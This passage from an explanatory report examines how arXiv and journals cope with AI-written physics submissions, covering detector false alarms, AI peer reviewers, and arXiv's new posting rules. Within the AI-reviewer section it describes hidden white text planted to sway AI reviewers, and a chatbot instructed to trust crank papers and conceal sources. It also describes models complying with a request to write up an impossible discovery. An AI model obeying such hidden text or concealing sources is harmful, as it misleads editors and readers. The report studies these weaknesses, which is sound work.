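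The boldest forecasters expect AI to overcome this last obstacle quickly. One physicist predicts that AI will do most of the creative steps by summer 2027, and an OpenAI researcher has asked whether it will solve quantum gravity within 12 months. There is some evidence of fast progress beyond pure calculation. OpenAI's pass rate on FrontierPhysics rose from 7 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 23 per cent with GPT-6 Astra. But every task in that test began with a question a physicist already thought worth asking.

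## Can AI systems do the filtering?

arXiv's moderators can't assume that anyone found the question behind a new submission worth asking, and in September 2026 they had more than 40,000 submissions to deal with. Software could help them by detecting text that an AI wrote, by finding errors, or by judging whether a claim matters. A tool that does one of these jobs well may be useless for the others. A perfect text detector would flag Schwartz's paper, which Claude drafted, and pass Eddington's derivation of 137, which he wrote himself. A perfect error-finder would pass a correct plot of e^(−x), like the one in Zhou's folder, although it adds nothing to physics.

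### Detecting machine-written text

Singh reports that Ginsparg has been building prototypes to detect LLM text. Like his old classifier, they use patterns of common words, but they also use the density of the text and the bullet-point structures that LLMs often produce. They also check for traces of machine translation, which can reveal paragraphs pasted in from elsewhere. He wants the software to flag papers for closer human review, because many authors use an LLM only to tidy their English.

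By July 2026 arXiv was using a detection algorithm to identify suspect papers. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that plenty of tools exist, but testing and installing them is the hard part, given their "short useful lifetime".

*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) measured how quickly detectors of AI-written text go out of date. The researchers had 23 LLMs, released between 2023 and 2026, rewrite 4,000 abstracts published before ChatGPT. They then trained detectors on the rewrites and set each one to wrongly flag 1 per cent of human abstracts. Detectors trained on examples from a given model caught almost all of that model's rewrites. Detectors trained only on a company's earlier models usually did well on its newer ones too, but they caught only 26.6 per cent of GPT-5's rewrites and 3.8 per cent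 of those by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model. The vocabulary of these two models differed most from that of their predecessors.

Collecting examples from every model doesn't fully solve the problem. When Nakajima and Mizuno ran all 23 detectors and flagged an abstract if any of them fired, they caught nearly every rewrite but also flagged 11.9 per cent of the human abstracts. (If the detectors had made their mistakes independently, the figure would have been 1 − 0.99²³, or 20.6 per cent.) A single detector trained on all 23 models kept false alarms to 0.8 per cent but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

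They also tested Pangram, a commercial detector. The AI conference NeurIPS used it in 2026 to screen one of its tracks and rejected 178 submissions without review. Pangram wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts, but it missed most of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. If people had written all of September's arXiv submissions without AI, then at these error rates Pangram would have raised about 8 false alarms, and the 23 detectors together would have raised about 4,800.

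Even the correct flags in this test would be a poor reason to reject a paper, because every rewritten abstract described research that people had done and a leading journal had published.

AI-text detectors have more trouble with papers full of equations. In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) removed proofs and ordinary paragraphs from arXiv papers posted before ChatGPT and had 15 LLMs fill the gaps. The detector Pangram 4 flagged only 32 per cent of the strongest models' proofs when it worked from text extracted from a PDF. Extraction scrambles the formulas, so the team trained a detector that uses an image of the page. It caught 92 per cent of these proofs and wrongly flagged one human passage in a thousand. The comparison favours the new detector because the team had trained it on passages of the same kind.

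Huang and colleagues also tested and rejected the idea that AI-written mathematics is detectable because it contains more mistakes. The detector apparently responds to habits of layout and phrasing, so a flag on a proof is no reason to think the proof is wrong.

### False alarms for second-language authors

*Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a 2023 test of seven detectors of AI-written text, one of which labelled nearly 98 per cent of English essays by Chinese students as machine-written. The detectors rarely made this mistake with native speakers. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin, which sells detection software, responded that it had found a significant gap between native and non-native speakers only for texts of under 300 words. That is somewhat reassuring for full papers, but many abstracts are shorter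 than 300 words.

*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) used the records of a company that edits academic English. The researchers ran 13 publicly available AI-text detectors on manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT, so every flag was a false alarm. The detectors' false alarm rates ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. Human editors had then polished the same manuscripts, which raised Fast-DetectGPT's rate from 25 to 32 per cent and lowered MAGE's from 17 to 8 per cent. The author and the content had not changed, so these detectors were partly measuring style. One of the three researchers works for the editing company, but the finding doesn't obviously favour its business.

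A low rate of false alarms isn't enough to recommend a detector. Binoculars flagged almost none of these manuscripts, but in Huang and colleagues' test it caught fewer than 1 per cent of the passages written by the strongest models.

Park and colleagues did not test commercial detectors, which are probably better. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) reports that the version of Pangram released in May 2026 gives fewer false alarms on non-native English. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and a rival, GPTZero, on student essays written before ChatGPT. Both very rarely labelled an essay as AI-written, but false alarms became much more common when the label "mixed" also counted as a flag. A journal that banned all AI help would therefore accuse more innocent authors than one that objected only to papers written entirely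 by AI.

### Finding planted errors

Researchers usually test how well an AI system finds errors by adding mistakes to real papers and counting how many it reports. *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025) describes an early experiment in which LLMs found the planted error in 7 of 13 computer science papers.

The best evidence from physics is a test by Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. They took 15 astrophysics preprints posted to arXiv on a single day in April 2026, too recently for any of the models to have trained on them. An LLM planted 177 errors in copies of the papers, ranging from subtle ones, such as a number that differed slightly between the abstract and the main text, to blatant ones, such as percentages that added up to more than 100. Twelve AI reviewers then read the papers. One of them, Skepthical, was built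 by the researchers. It uses several LLMs, runs code to check numbers and algebra, and retrieves cited papers. The table gives the share of errors that six of the reviewers found.

| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 46.7% | 80.0% | 73.8% | 82.2% | 70.6% |
| GPT-5.5, long instructions | 18.2% | 79.5% | 75.6% | 72.7% | 61.3% |
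| Claude Code, long instructions | 26.7% | 91.1% | 71.4% | 55.6% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence request | 22.2% | 80.0% | 73.8% | 66.7% | 60.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one-sentence request | 9.3% | 55.8% | 32.5% | 48.8% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence request | 4.4% | 13.3% | 2.4% | 26.7% | 11.9% |

An author who asks a chatbot for a referee report may therefore get a useful check or almost none, depending on the model. The result also depends on the instructions. When the researchers asked Claude Code in one sentence to review the paper, it read the PDF and replied, finding only 28.8 per cent of the errors. With detailed instructions, it wrote and ran 21 scripts to check the calculations and found more than twice as many errors.

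Most reviewers were bad at catching false statements about earlier work. Claude Code could download the cited papers but never did, even with the long instructions. Skepthical is built to download them, which probably explains why it did better. The other reviewers caught up with it on a second set of papers, in machine learning, where the models' training seemed to have covered the literature already. GPT-5.5 with long instructions found 81 per cent of all the errors in that set, against 61 per cent in astrophysics. Tests of AI reviewers most often use machine learning papers, so they may overstate how well the reviewers would do in physics.

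Citation-checking software tests whether a cited paper supports the statement, but not whether the cited paper is reliable. A viXra author who accurately cites other viXra papers would pass.

False alarms were fairly rare. Zubeldia and colleagues also gave the reviewers the original papers, without planted errors, and had a panel of LLMs and automatic checks assess each complaint. For every reviewer except two small models, less than 9 per cent of the complaints about the astrophysics papers were clearly false. Complaints about mathematics were the least reliable. Among the stronger systems, 30 per cent of mathematical complaints were clearly false, compared with 3 per cent of general complaints.

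Skepthical generated 106 complaints about these 15 ordinary preprints, or about seven per paper, and the panel judged only about three of the 106 clearly false. Most real papers evidently contain something a careful reader could object to, so an editor who rejected every paper with a valid complaint against it would publish very little.

A report that finds nothing serious is reassuring only if the reviewer is good at finding serious errors. Suppose half the papers in a batch contain one serious error, and the reviewer never reports a serious error in a sound paper. If the reviewer finds 70.6 per cent of the errors, as Skepthical did, a paper that passes has a 23 per cent chance of containing one (0.294 ÷ 1.294). If it finds only 11.9 per cent, as Gemini did, the chance is 47 per cent, hardly lower than the 50 per cent before the review.

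These rates come from a small test. Other LLMs decided whether a review had caught an error, and a person checked their decisions for only one paper. None of the twelve reviewers was human, so the test doesn't show how a human referee would have scored on the same papers. The planted errors are also all local, meaning a reviewer can point to the wrong line. Hsu's paper had no such line in its central calculation, and three leading models missed what was wrong with it until Oppenheim told them where to look.

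### Reviewing whole papers

An AI reviewer can flag a problem and still approve the paper. In *BadScientist* (2025), Jiang, Feng and colleagues had GPT-5 write machine learning papers about experiments that nobody had run. Three older OpenAI models then scored them, with the pass mark set so that the models would accept real papers at about the same rate as ICLR. The models accepted a large share of the fabricated papers, and in some batches most of them. They often gave a paper a passing score in the same review that raised concerns about its integrity. When the researchers told the models to look for fabrication, they raised more concerns but also accepted more papers.

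Better models might do better, but part of the task is impossible for reviewers that see only the text, as these did, because a paper with invented data can be consistent. Human referees also missed Schön's invented data. The mismatch between comments and scores is a more specific problem, which editors can avoid by reading the comments and ignoring the scores.

Another reason to ignore the scores is that they may be too generous and open to manipulation. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) had AI systems review papers that ICLR had rejected, and the scores were already above the borderline for acceptance. Their authors may have improved the papers before posting them on arXiv, which would explain some of the high scores. The experiment then added text in tiny white type, invisible to a human reader, to try to sway the AI's verdict, and an author could try the same when submitting to a journal.

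The largest real trial took place at AAAI-26, a major AI conference, where the organisers gave every paper in full review one AI review alongside at least two human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under $1 each. The AI reviews included no scores or recommendations.

The organisers then surveyed authors and reviewers and received 5,834 responses. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher than the human ones for identifying technical errors, but they also thought the AI reviews contained more technical errors and overemphasised minor issues. About 54 per cent found the AI reviews useful and 20 per cent did not. The respondents had chosen to take part and knew which reviews were the AI's, so the results may overrepresent enthusiasts. OpenAI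 donated the computing.

Among the reviewers and committee members who answered, 47 per cent agreed that the AI had found something a human would have struggled to catch, and 49 per cent agreed that it had missed something a human would probably have caught. Only 14 per cent said the AI had changed their view of the paper. In written comments, the most common complaint was that the AI was poor at judging a paper's novelty, significance and impact.

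A test with planted faults supported the same conclusion. Biswas and colleagues planted 783 faults in published papers, and the system caught 76 per cent of those in correctness but only 45 per cent of those in significance. One stage of the system, which dealt only with significance, had caught 53 per cent of the significance faults, so the system dropped some of that stage's findings when it assembled the final review.

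These were machine learning papers and 2025 models, so the results could be different for physics papers and newer models. But judging significance also depends on specialists' knowledge of their own field, much of which isn't in any paper.

### GPT-5.1 and the viXra papers

In their 2026 study of LLMs, Collins and colleagues tested how easily someone could mislead a chatbot about what physicists believe. Hartmut Grote and Patrick Sutton, physics professors at Cardiff University, chose ten viXra papers on the fine-structure constant and ten on gravitational waves. Two other team members uploaded each set to a custom version of ChatGPT, based on GPT-5.1. They told it to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream physics and not to give references that would lead back to viXra. They did not retrain the model. Choosing the papers took about ten hours per topic, and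 setting up the chatbot took a few more.

The team put five questions about the fine-structure constant and six about gravitational waves to the altered chatbots and to ordinary GPT-5.1. Two experts marked each answer out of ten for correctness. Ordinary GPT-5.1 received between 6 and 10, and the altered versions between 0 and 2. These are four of the questions:

| Question | Ordinary GPT-5.1 | Marks | GPT-5.1 with viXra papers | Marks |
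|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a deeper law explain the fine-structure constant? | Not yet | 6 and 10 | Yes | 1 and 1 |
| Can optimal packing algorithms give its value? | There is no theoretical basis for this | 7 and 8 | Yes, through the packing of spheres | 0 and 0 |
| What are gravitational waves? | Ripples in spacetime from accelerating masses | 7 and 9 | Variations in the gravitational field or the vacuum | 0.5 and 2 |
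| Has LIGO detected them? | Yes, dozens of times | 8 and 7 | Yes, but they are not waves of spacetime curvature | 2 and 2 |

The altered chatbots wrote long, orderly answers with headings and sources. The team members who were not physicists said they could not have told the good answers from the bad ones without help.

Some of the mistakes are easy to check, however. One answer described the viXra formulas for the fine-structure constant as "independent but mutually consistent". It included two formulas that give 1/α as 137.035999037 and 137.035999112, and reported that the measured value lies between them. The Particle Data Group's value, 137.035999177, is higher than both and differs from the nearer one by about three times the experimental uncertainty. Another answer cited a theory in which electrons are knots in spacetime, which gives 136.85, far outside the experimental uncertainty.

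The study asked only eleven questions. The experts who marked the answers had also chosen the viXra papers and written the questions, so they could easily tell which chatbot had written each answer. The team told the altered chatbots to trust the papers, so their answers can't show whether GPT-5.1 would have recognized the papers as unreliable on its own. Ordinary GPT-5.1 did well, but any textbook or encyclopedia would have helped with the questions. GPT-5.1 is also a year old.

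Many AI systems look up sources before they answer, so whoever chooses the sources for an AI reviewer has a lot of influence on its verdict. An honest editor could skew the verdict by accident, by using a tool that searches the open web for related work on a subject where most of the recent papers are crank papers.

### An impossible LIGO event

Collins and colleagues also gave several models a false discovery to write up for a journal such as *Physical Review Letters*. LIGO, the observatory that first detected gravitational waves, had supposedly seen a black hole of 1,000 solar masses and a neutron star of 10 solar masses spiralling together. Only one or two of the models objected that a neutron star can't be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, because it would collapse. None noticed that LIGO could not have detected such a pair.

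The second problem takes one line to calculate. The frequency of the waves rises as two objects spiral together, and for a black hole that doesn't spin, the spiral ends at about

f = c³ / (6^(3/2) πGM) ≈ 4,400 Hz ÷ (total mass in solar masses).

For 1,010 solar masses, f is about 4.4 Hz. Ground vibrations drown out signals below roughly 10 Hz, so LIGO would have missed the whole spiral. LIGO's analysts measure masses by comparing a signal with a bank of calculated waveforms, and, according to Collins and colleagues, the bank doesn't include systems this heavy.

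The team asked another set of models whether detectors like LIGO could pick up a symmetrical "breathing" wave. Most gave a bland description of how the detectors work. Some made bizarre suggestions that ignored basic facts, such as the fact that a detector with arms several kilometres long can't be turned.

These results are worse than those on planted errors, but the LIGO prompt asked for a paper rather than a check of the claim. Models tend to do what a user asks, and one that wrote up the discovery might have rejected it if asked whether it was possible. The paper doesn't name the models that failed, so nobody can repeat the test with their successors. An editor can still guard against this problem by asking an AI whether a claim could be true before asking for help with anything else.

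### Can models reason about unfamiliar laws?

A filter for new theories has to be able to assess ideas that conflict with established physics. If a model can only compare a theory with standard physics, it will reject good new theories along with bad ones. Zhang (2026) tested this in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* by inventing worlds with different laws.

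In one world, force equals mass times velocity instead of mass times acceleration, so a pushed block moves at full speed at once and stops when the push ends. Another follows Aristotle's physics. In the hardest, Decay World, every measurable quantity shrinks by 1 per cent a second, including the swing of a spring, the temperature of a cup and the size of an orbit.

The models had to work out each world's laws from only 10 to 12 everyday descriptions of what happens there, then restate the laws precisely, predict new cases and review their own work. A list of forbidden words, such as "energy" and "friction", was meant to stop them from using textbook physics. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each made five attempts at each world. An attempt passed if it succeeded at every step before the review. In each of the first two worlds, 6 of 15 attempts passed, and in Decay World none did.

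The marking was so strict that a model could fail for using a forbidden word, even to say that it didn't apply. In the first world, GPT-5.5 got the physics right every time but failed three attempts because it organised its rules badly. If we count only the physics, 9 of the 15 attempts in that world would have passed.

In 60 numerical predictions about Decay World, the models never got the direction of a change wrong, but they got the size wrong 23 times. Most often, they assumed that energy was what decayed and calculated everything else from it. For example, a spring that swings 10 cm to either side should lose 1 per cent of its swing each second, leaving 10 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 3.7 cm after 100 seconds. But a spring's energy is proportional to the square of its swing, so a model that takes 1 per cent a second from the energy gets 10 × 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 6.1 cm. Someone using such a model to check a new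 theory could receive a confident report of a contradiction that came from the model's own mistake.

The models also usually missed their own errors. When an attempt contained a physics mistake, the model's review reported none in 5 of 6 cases in the first world, 7 of 9 in Aristotle's and 10 of 15 in Decay World.

Zhang used two LLMs as judges and settled their disagreements by hand. He sided with the OpenAI judge in 14 of 17 disputes in Aristotle's world, but with the Claude judge in 10 of 12 in the force-and-velocity world. In Decay World, the OpenAI judge sometimes reported forbidden words that were not in the text. Editors can catch that kind of mistake automatically by requiring an AI reviewer to quote the passage it objects to and then searching the paper for the quotation.

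Five attempts per model are too few to rank the three models, and all three now have successors. One successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 87 per cent on a condensed-matter theory benchmark that Ansari and colleagues had corrected. But the benchmark tests established physics, and a model could do very well on it and still fall back on familiar laws when a theory changes them.

### What to leave to the software

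AI reviews cost little, but checking the complaints in them takes a lot of time. At AAAI's price, reviewing all of September's submissions to arXiv would cost at most about $40,000. If the reviews contained seven complaints per paper, as Skepthical's did, moderators would have to look into about 285,000 complaints. At ten minutes each, that would take about 47,500 hours, or a month's work for 300 people. An author could deal with the seven complaints about their own paper in just over an hour.

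The author should see the AI's report before anyone else does. The most useful complaints come with evidence someone can check in minutes, such as a script that gives a different number or a sentence from a cited paper that contradicts the author. A text detector can't supply such evidence. Its result is at most a reason for a moderator to read a paper more closely, and should never be enough to reject one.

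Specialists would still have to decide whether the paper's argument addresses its question and whether the question is worth asking, since AI reviewers have been worst at judging significance and at finding faults that can't be traced to a single line. Specialists should also make every decision to reject, partly because a model's objection is most likely to be wrong when the theory is unfamiliar.

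A specific complaint would also help moderators recognise a crank claim. Cranks hold to their claims despite correction, but moderators have seldom had time to correct anyone. If an AI report shows that an equation adds a length to a temperature, the author can fix the equation, explain why the report is wrong, or ignore the report. A moderator can learn a lot from the author's response. The author may ask a chatbot to write the reply, so the moderator would have to check that it deals with the equation.

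## What have arXiv and the journals changed, and who bears the cost?

A moderator who sent every author specific complaints and weighed the replies would soon fall behind. Cutts (2026), in *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually*, says arXiv has about 300 volunteer moderators, so September's submissions averaged about 135 per moderator, or six every working day. Scientific American had counted about 200 moderators a few years earlier. If arXiv still had 200 in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and arXiv received 17,271 papers, the average load has since grown by more than half.

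Between October 2025 and October 2026, arXiv introduced four rules to protect these volunteers' time. It required some kinds of paper to be peer reviewed first, made it harder for newcomers to submit, began suspending authors for submitting unchecked AI output, and limited how many papers each person may submit. These rules reduce moderators' work partly by shifting it to others, usually journal referees, established researchers or the authors themselves.

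### Peer review before posting

On 31 October 2025 arXiv changed how its computer science section treats review articles, which survey existing research, and position papers, which argue for an opinion. According to arXiv's announcement, *Attention Authors* (2025), both must now pass peer review at a journal or conference before arXiv will consider them. Authors must include proof of acceptance, and arXiv will probably reject papers without it.

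arXiv's reason, quoted in HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications*, is that LLMs have made papers "fast and easy to write", especially papers without new results. arXiv used to receive a few good surveys, mostly by senior researchers. By late 2025 it was getting hundreds of surveys a month, according to a Decrypt report reposted by MEXC. arXiv complained that many were little more than annotated bibliographies.

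The rule doesn't apply to physics or to ordinary research papers, and 404 Media corrected an early report that overstated its scope. Moderators had previously accepted surveys and position papers at their own discretion, so arXiv could describe the change as a new practice under an existing policy. The Decoder reported that other arXiv sections might adopt it.

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, objected that the rule would hurt young and less well-connected authors. The rule also creates more work for journal referees, who are usually volunteers, as arXiv's moderators are. If a moderator spends five minutes on a survey and two referees spend four hours each, journal review takes 96 times as much volunteer time. The rule can still reduce the total work if it deters most of the people who would have sent arXiv a survey they had put no effort into.

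### Endorsement by a person

Until January 2026, new authors could usually submit to arXiv without a personal endorsement if they had an email address at a university or research institute. Since 21 January, first-time authors have needed an established arXiv author in their own field to vouch for them. People who have already posted in the same section are exempt. Ralph Wijers, the Amsterdam astronomer who chairs arXiv's editorial council, said arXiv wanted to curb the growing number of fraudulent submissions (Library Learning Space, 2026).

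Singh had called for discussing this idea three months earlier, after hearing that a chatbot had advised Ginsparg's son to register with an institutional address. Such an address is no longer enough by itself. A chatbot can still draft a request to an endorser, but a researcher has to agree to it.

An endorser must have written a certain number of recent papers in the field. arXiv asks endorsers to know the author or look at the paper, and to refuse anyone unfamiliar with the field's basic facts. At least one endorser now asks strangers for a full draft and runs it through an AI reviewer before deciding, which is more than arXiv requires.

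One objection to endorsement is that it favours people with contacts. *Open Letter* (2026), which an independent researcher posted on Zenodo, argues that the system puts some groups at a structural disadvantage. The researcher proposed a provisional route for authors without an endorser, in which arXiv would hold the paper and review it internally. By the researcher's account, arXiv did not address the substance of the criticism. When the researcher disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation, arXiv replied that "we cannot make exceptions".

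arXiv's general defence is that endorsement costs far less than peer review, and that people who can't get it may still publish in journals or on their own websites. This is true, but it offers little to someone whose problem is that nobody in the field reads those places. arXiv also advises authors to look for endorsers among the people they cite, while warning them not to email large numbers of strangers.

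The January rule probably affected amateurs less than the complaints suggest, because people without an institutional address already needed an endorser. It had more effect on people with an institutional address but few contacts, such as a student at a small university whose supervisor doesn't post on arXiv. Some of them write sound papers, so the rule presumably increases false rejections. But it also makes throwaway accounts harder to create, since each one needs an endorser and arXiv can revoke an endorsement.

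### A year's suspension for unchecked AI output

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced on X that authors who post unchecked LLM output face a one-year ban. 404 Media quotes him as arguing that "we can't trust anything in the paper" if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that its authors didn't check what an LLM wrote.

His examples were references to papers that don't exist and chatbot remarks left in the text. One such remark was a note that the data in a table was only illustrative and should be replaced with the real numbers from the experiment. These are much better grounds for punishment than a text detector's score. Anyone can look up a reference, and an author who uses an LLM only to improve their English has no reason to leave an invented one in the paper.

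The process can start with arXiv's detection software or with a reader's complaint after the paper has appeared. According to AI Directory, Dietterich told 404 Media that a moderator and a section chair must both confirm the problem before arXiv imposes a ban, and that the author can appeal. Researchers whose papers are rejected in the ordinary way can appeal too, but arXiv's help page *Appealing a moderation decision* says that a denial is final, that arXiv will not give detailed reasons, and that a section chair is very unlikely to overrule a moderator about a paper's content. Gisin complained in 2015 that arXiv wouldn't explain a rejection, and under these rules he would get much the same answer today.

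Dietterich said that after the one-year suspension, authors must get each new paper accepted at a reputable peer-reviewed venue before posting it. Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, described a milder practice to CERN Courier in July. Suspended authors can ask for reinstatement, and arXiv requires peer review first in some cases, depending on the offence. It typically drops this requirement after three accepted papers.

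Co-authors normally share responsibility for the whole paper, provided they agreed to be on it, so a careful physicist could be suspended from arXiv for a year because a collaborator pasted in invented references. arXiv makes an exception for collaborations with thousands of members, letting the collaboration find and discipline the person who submitted the paper, although arXiv may suspend that person as well. Sigurðsson said that people outside a collaboration have also submitted papers in its name without telling it.

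arXiv regards the suspension as enforcement of an old rule, under which everyone who signs a paper answers for all of it, however they produced it. Anna Abalkina, a research integrity specialist at the Free University of Berlin, welcomed the ban. She told Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) that science has many rules and few ways to enforce them. In her view, the main targets are paper mills, businesses that produce papers for sale, rather than legitimate authors.

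Reese Richardson of Northwestern University doubted that arXiv could apply the rule at scale. He cited a study by Zhenyue Zhao and others, including Ginsparg, that found nearly 150,000 invented references in papers posted to four preprint servers in 2025. The study estimated that thousands of manuscripts with such references will appear on arXiv every year. If arXiv pursued 3,000 of them and each took two hours, including any appeal, the work would take 6,000 hours a year, or about three people working full-time.

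Richardson pointed out that authors would have little reason to worry if arXiv pursued only a few cases. How much they worry also depends on what they would lose. Suppose checking the references takes two hours and an author who skips it has a 1 in 100 chance of a suspension. Checking is then worthwhile for anyone who would give up more than 200 hours of work to avoid a year without arXiv. A young physicist looking for a job would easily meet that condition, but many of the people arXiv most wants to deter have the least to lose. Someone who wants to post a single theory of the universe might not meet it, and neither would a paper mill that can replace a suspended customer with a new one.

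The rule also has no effect on authors who remove fake references and chatbot remarks from bad papers. The Next Web notes that it will miss plausible but incorrect claims, fabricated data and fluent papers with no scientific content. Hsu's paper would have passed because it had real references and no leftover chatbot remarks. An amateur with a chatbot-built theory of gravity can ask another chatbot to look up every citation, which removes the evidence without improving the theory. As AI tools get better at checking references on their own, fewer bad papers will contain the mistakes that arXiv can punish.

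### Two papers a month

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has allowed each person two new submissions per calendar month and three active submissions at a time, counted across all categories. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) pointed out that the limit on active submissions dates from 2024, and that rejected papers count towards the new monthly cap but papers submitted by a co-author do not. A separate limit allows one revision a week after a paper's fifth version.

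According to Boboris, arXiv made the change because AI has removed the practical limit on how fast anyone could write papers. Moderators used to decide case by case how to restrain the few people who went far beyond that limit, but now one rule applies to everybody. She called the cap a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

Avasthi has made the most detailed case against the cap. She thinks arXiv should restrict only a small group of authors if, as Dietterich says, that group causes the trouble. The cap instead affects a laboratory that finishes three papers after two years of work, or a student who wants to post several thesis chapters. A mistaken rejection uses up one of an author's two submissions for the month, but withdrawing a paper before arXiv announces it does not. A cautious author may therefore withdraw an unusual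 paper rather than risk rejection. She also complains that arXiv has given no criteria for lifting the cap.

In a statement that Gault quotes, Dietterich replies that low-quality submissions were already delaying honest authors' papers. arXiv also argues that a common rule divides moderators' time more fairly than letting each moderator set limits. Cutts is sympathetic too, because more papers don't necessarily mean more progress.

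The cap of two papers a month won't affect most physicists much, since it still allows 24 a year. It mainly delays people who finish several papers at once, and they can post the rest in the following months. A delay of a few weeks can matter, though, when two groups are racing to publish the same result, because an arXiv date can show who was first.

arXiv hopes that authors who have to choose will send only their strongest work. This could help with experienced researchers, who often know which of their papers are thin, and moderators can't easily get that information in any other way. It won't help much with authors whose chatbot has told them that every paper is a breakthrough.

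The cap is also easy to get around. The astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns submitting, and arXiv advises co-authors to coordinate. Avasthi notes that a paper mill can do the same. Ten co-authors with their own accounts can submit 20 papers a month between them. The endorsement rule makes this harder, since a mill that needs more accounts also needs more endorsers. But it doesn't affect groups whose members have all posted before.

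The first figures show no fall in arXiv submissions under the author cap. According to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), arXiv received 42,152 submissions in October, another record and 4.4 per cent more than in September. Submissions had grown by an average of about 3.7 per cent a month over the previous year. With a cap of two papers each, at least 21,076 different people must have submitted something in October.

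Perhaps few papers had come from people above the limit, or perhaps their co-authors submitted the extra ones. The total might also have risen further without the limit. One month is too short to tell, and arXiv could still benefit if the papers that disappeared were the ones that took moderators the most time.

### The pressure on journals

When arXiv makes peer review a condition for posting, it relies on journals that have the same problem. Banks (2026) reports in *How scientific publishers are fighting back against fraudulent papermills* that AI and paper mills have given publishers "countless headaches". The condition also gives authors another reason to submit weak papers to journals. That makes the word "reputable" in Dietterich's announcement important, since some journals will print almost anything for a fee. arXiv also reserves the right to refuse papers that a journal has accepted.

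The main physics publishers, including the American Physical Society, IOP Publishing and AIP Publishing, have AI policies similar to arXiv's. They don't let authors list a chatbot as an author, and they expect authors to disclose any substantial use of one. Disclosure helps referees decide what to check. A referee who knows that an LLM did the algebra can ask for an independent recalculation, or for a control if the LLM proposed the method.

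But the editor has to trust the author's description. Hsu's acknowledgements in *Physics Letters B* named three models but didn't mention that one of them had proposed the paper's central test. Disclosure can also put honest authors at a disadvantage. If referees distrust AI-assisted work, an author who reports it risks a harsher review and could avoid that risk by keeping quiet, unless somebody found out.

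Cutts reports that several journals and conferences outside physics now limit how much each author can submit, as arXiv does. In August 2025, the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that hosts preprint servers, stopped taking new papers on its general server, OSF Preprints. Closing a server to new papers keeps out all sound work along with the unreliable work.

Editors can also save referees' time by rejecting more papers without sending them for review. Because good prose is no longer a useful guide to a paper's quality, they would probably then give more weight to the author's name and institution.

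### Other proposals

Critics and supporters of arXiv's rules have suggested other ways to control the flow of submissions. The table compares how four of them would probably affect the chances of accepting an unreliable paper and of rejecting a sound one.

| Proposal | False acceptance | False rejection | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submission fee | Falls for papers that authors produce in bulk | Rises for authors with little money | Authors |
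| Visible label for checking status | Unchanged, but readers get a warning | Falls at the server, though readers may ignore unchecked papers | Whoever does the checking |
| AI check before submission | Falls for papers with local errors | Rises if the AI objects to unfamiliar ideas | Authors |
| Separate server for AI-written work | Falls on the main server if authors are honest | Rises for sound AI-assisted papers | Authors who admit to using AI |

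A fee would make up for some of the effort that LLMs have removed from writing a paper. It would be a bigger deterrent to a paper mill that posts hundreds of papers than to a physicist who posts three. But willingness to pay is a poor sign of quality. The man in Milton's account who spent more than $25,000 on equipment for his unified theory would hardly have hesitated to pay a $50 fee, while a student in a poor country might not have been able to afford it.

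A deposit that arXiv refunds on acceptance would be fairer. Suppose moderators accept 95 per cent of sound papers and 10 per cent of unsound ones. With a deposit of $50, the author of a sound paper would lose $2.50 on average and the author of an unsound one $45. That difference would matter to a paper mill, but a sincere crank would expect to get the money back. A poor student would still have to find $50 in advance.

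Hahnel prefers to label every contribution with its status and to keep that status "visible and portable", so that a reader who finds a copy on another site can still see what anyone has checked. In physics, a label could record that another group had repeated the calculation, or that the proof had passed a check in Lean. A server could then post an odd paper without appearing to approve of it. But physicists learned to ignore arXiv's general physics category, and an "unchecked" label could lead them to ignore every newcomer's paper too, in which case nobody would check those papers.

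Hahnel's call for authors to check their work with AI first already has some institutional support. In August 2026, the American Economic Association partnered with Refine, an AI tool that comments on manuscripts. For authors who care whether they are right, this is the most promising of the four ideas, because it finds many ordinary mistakes and puts no burden on other people. But it could also help people who only want to look right, by removing the invented references and mismatched numbers that might have helped a moderator recognise a worthless paper.

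Avasthi proposes that arXiv ask for a record of how authors did the work, including data, code, earlier versions and a log of what AI tools did. Papers with a good record would go through quickly, while those that readers would have to take entirely on trust would wait for closer inspection. She argues that honest authors produce such a record anyway, and that faking one convincingly for many papers is difficult.

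This should work better for experiments than for theory. A theorist's record may be little more than notes and code, which a chatbot can also produce. Brooks had a huge transcript and working code, and Schwartz had Claude's bogus verification documents, so a moderator would have to inspect the contents of such a record.

A separate server for AI-assisted papers would reduce the work of arXiv's moderators only if authors honestly chose the right server or software could sort the papers for them. viXra already has a separate archive for such papers, but a serious physicist has little reason to post there. If arXiv excluded every paper in which an LLM did the calculations or wrote the draft, it would lose Schwartz's paper and possibly the gluon formula, while authors who hid their use of AI could still post on arXiv.

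## What follows for AI systems that generate hypotheses?

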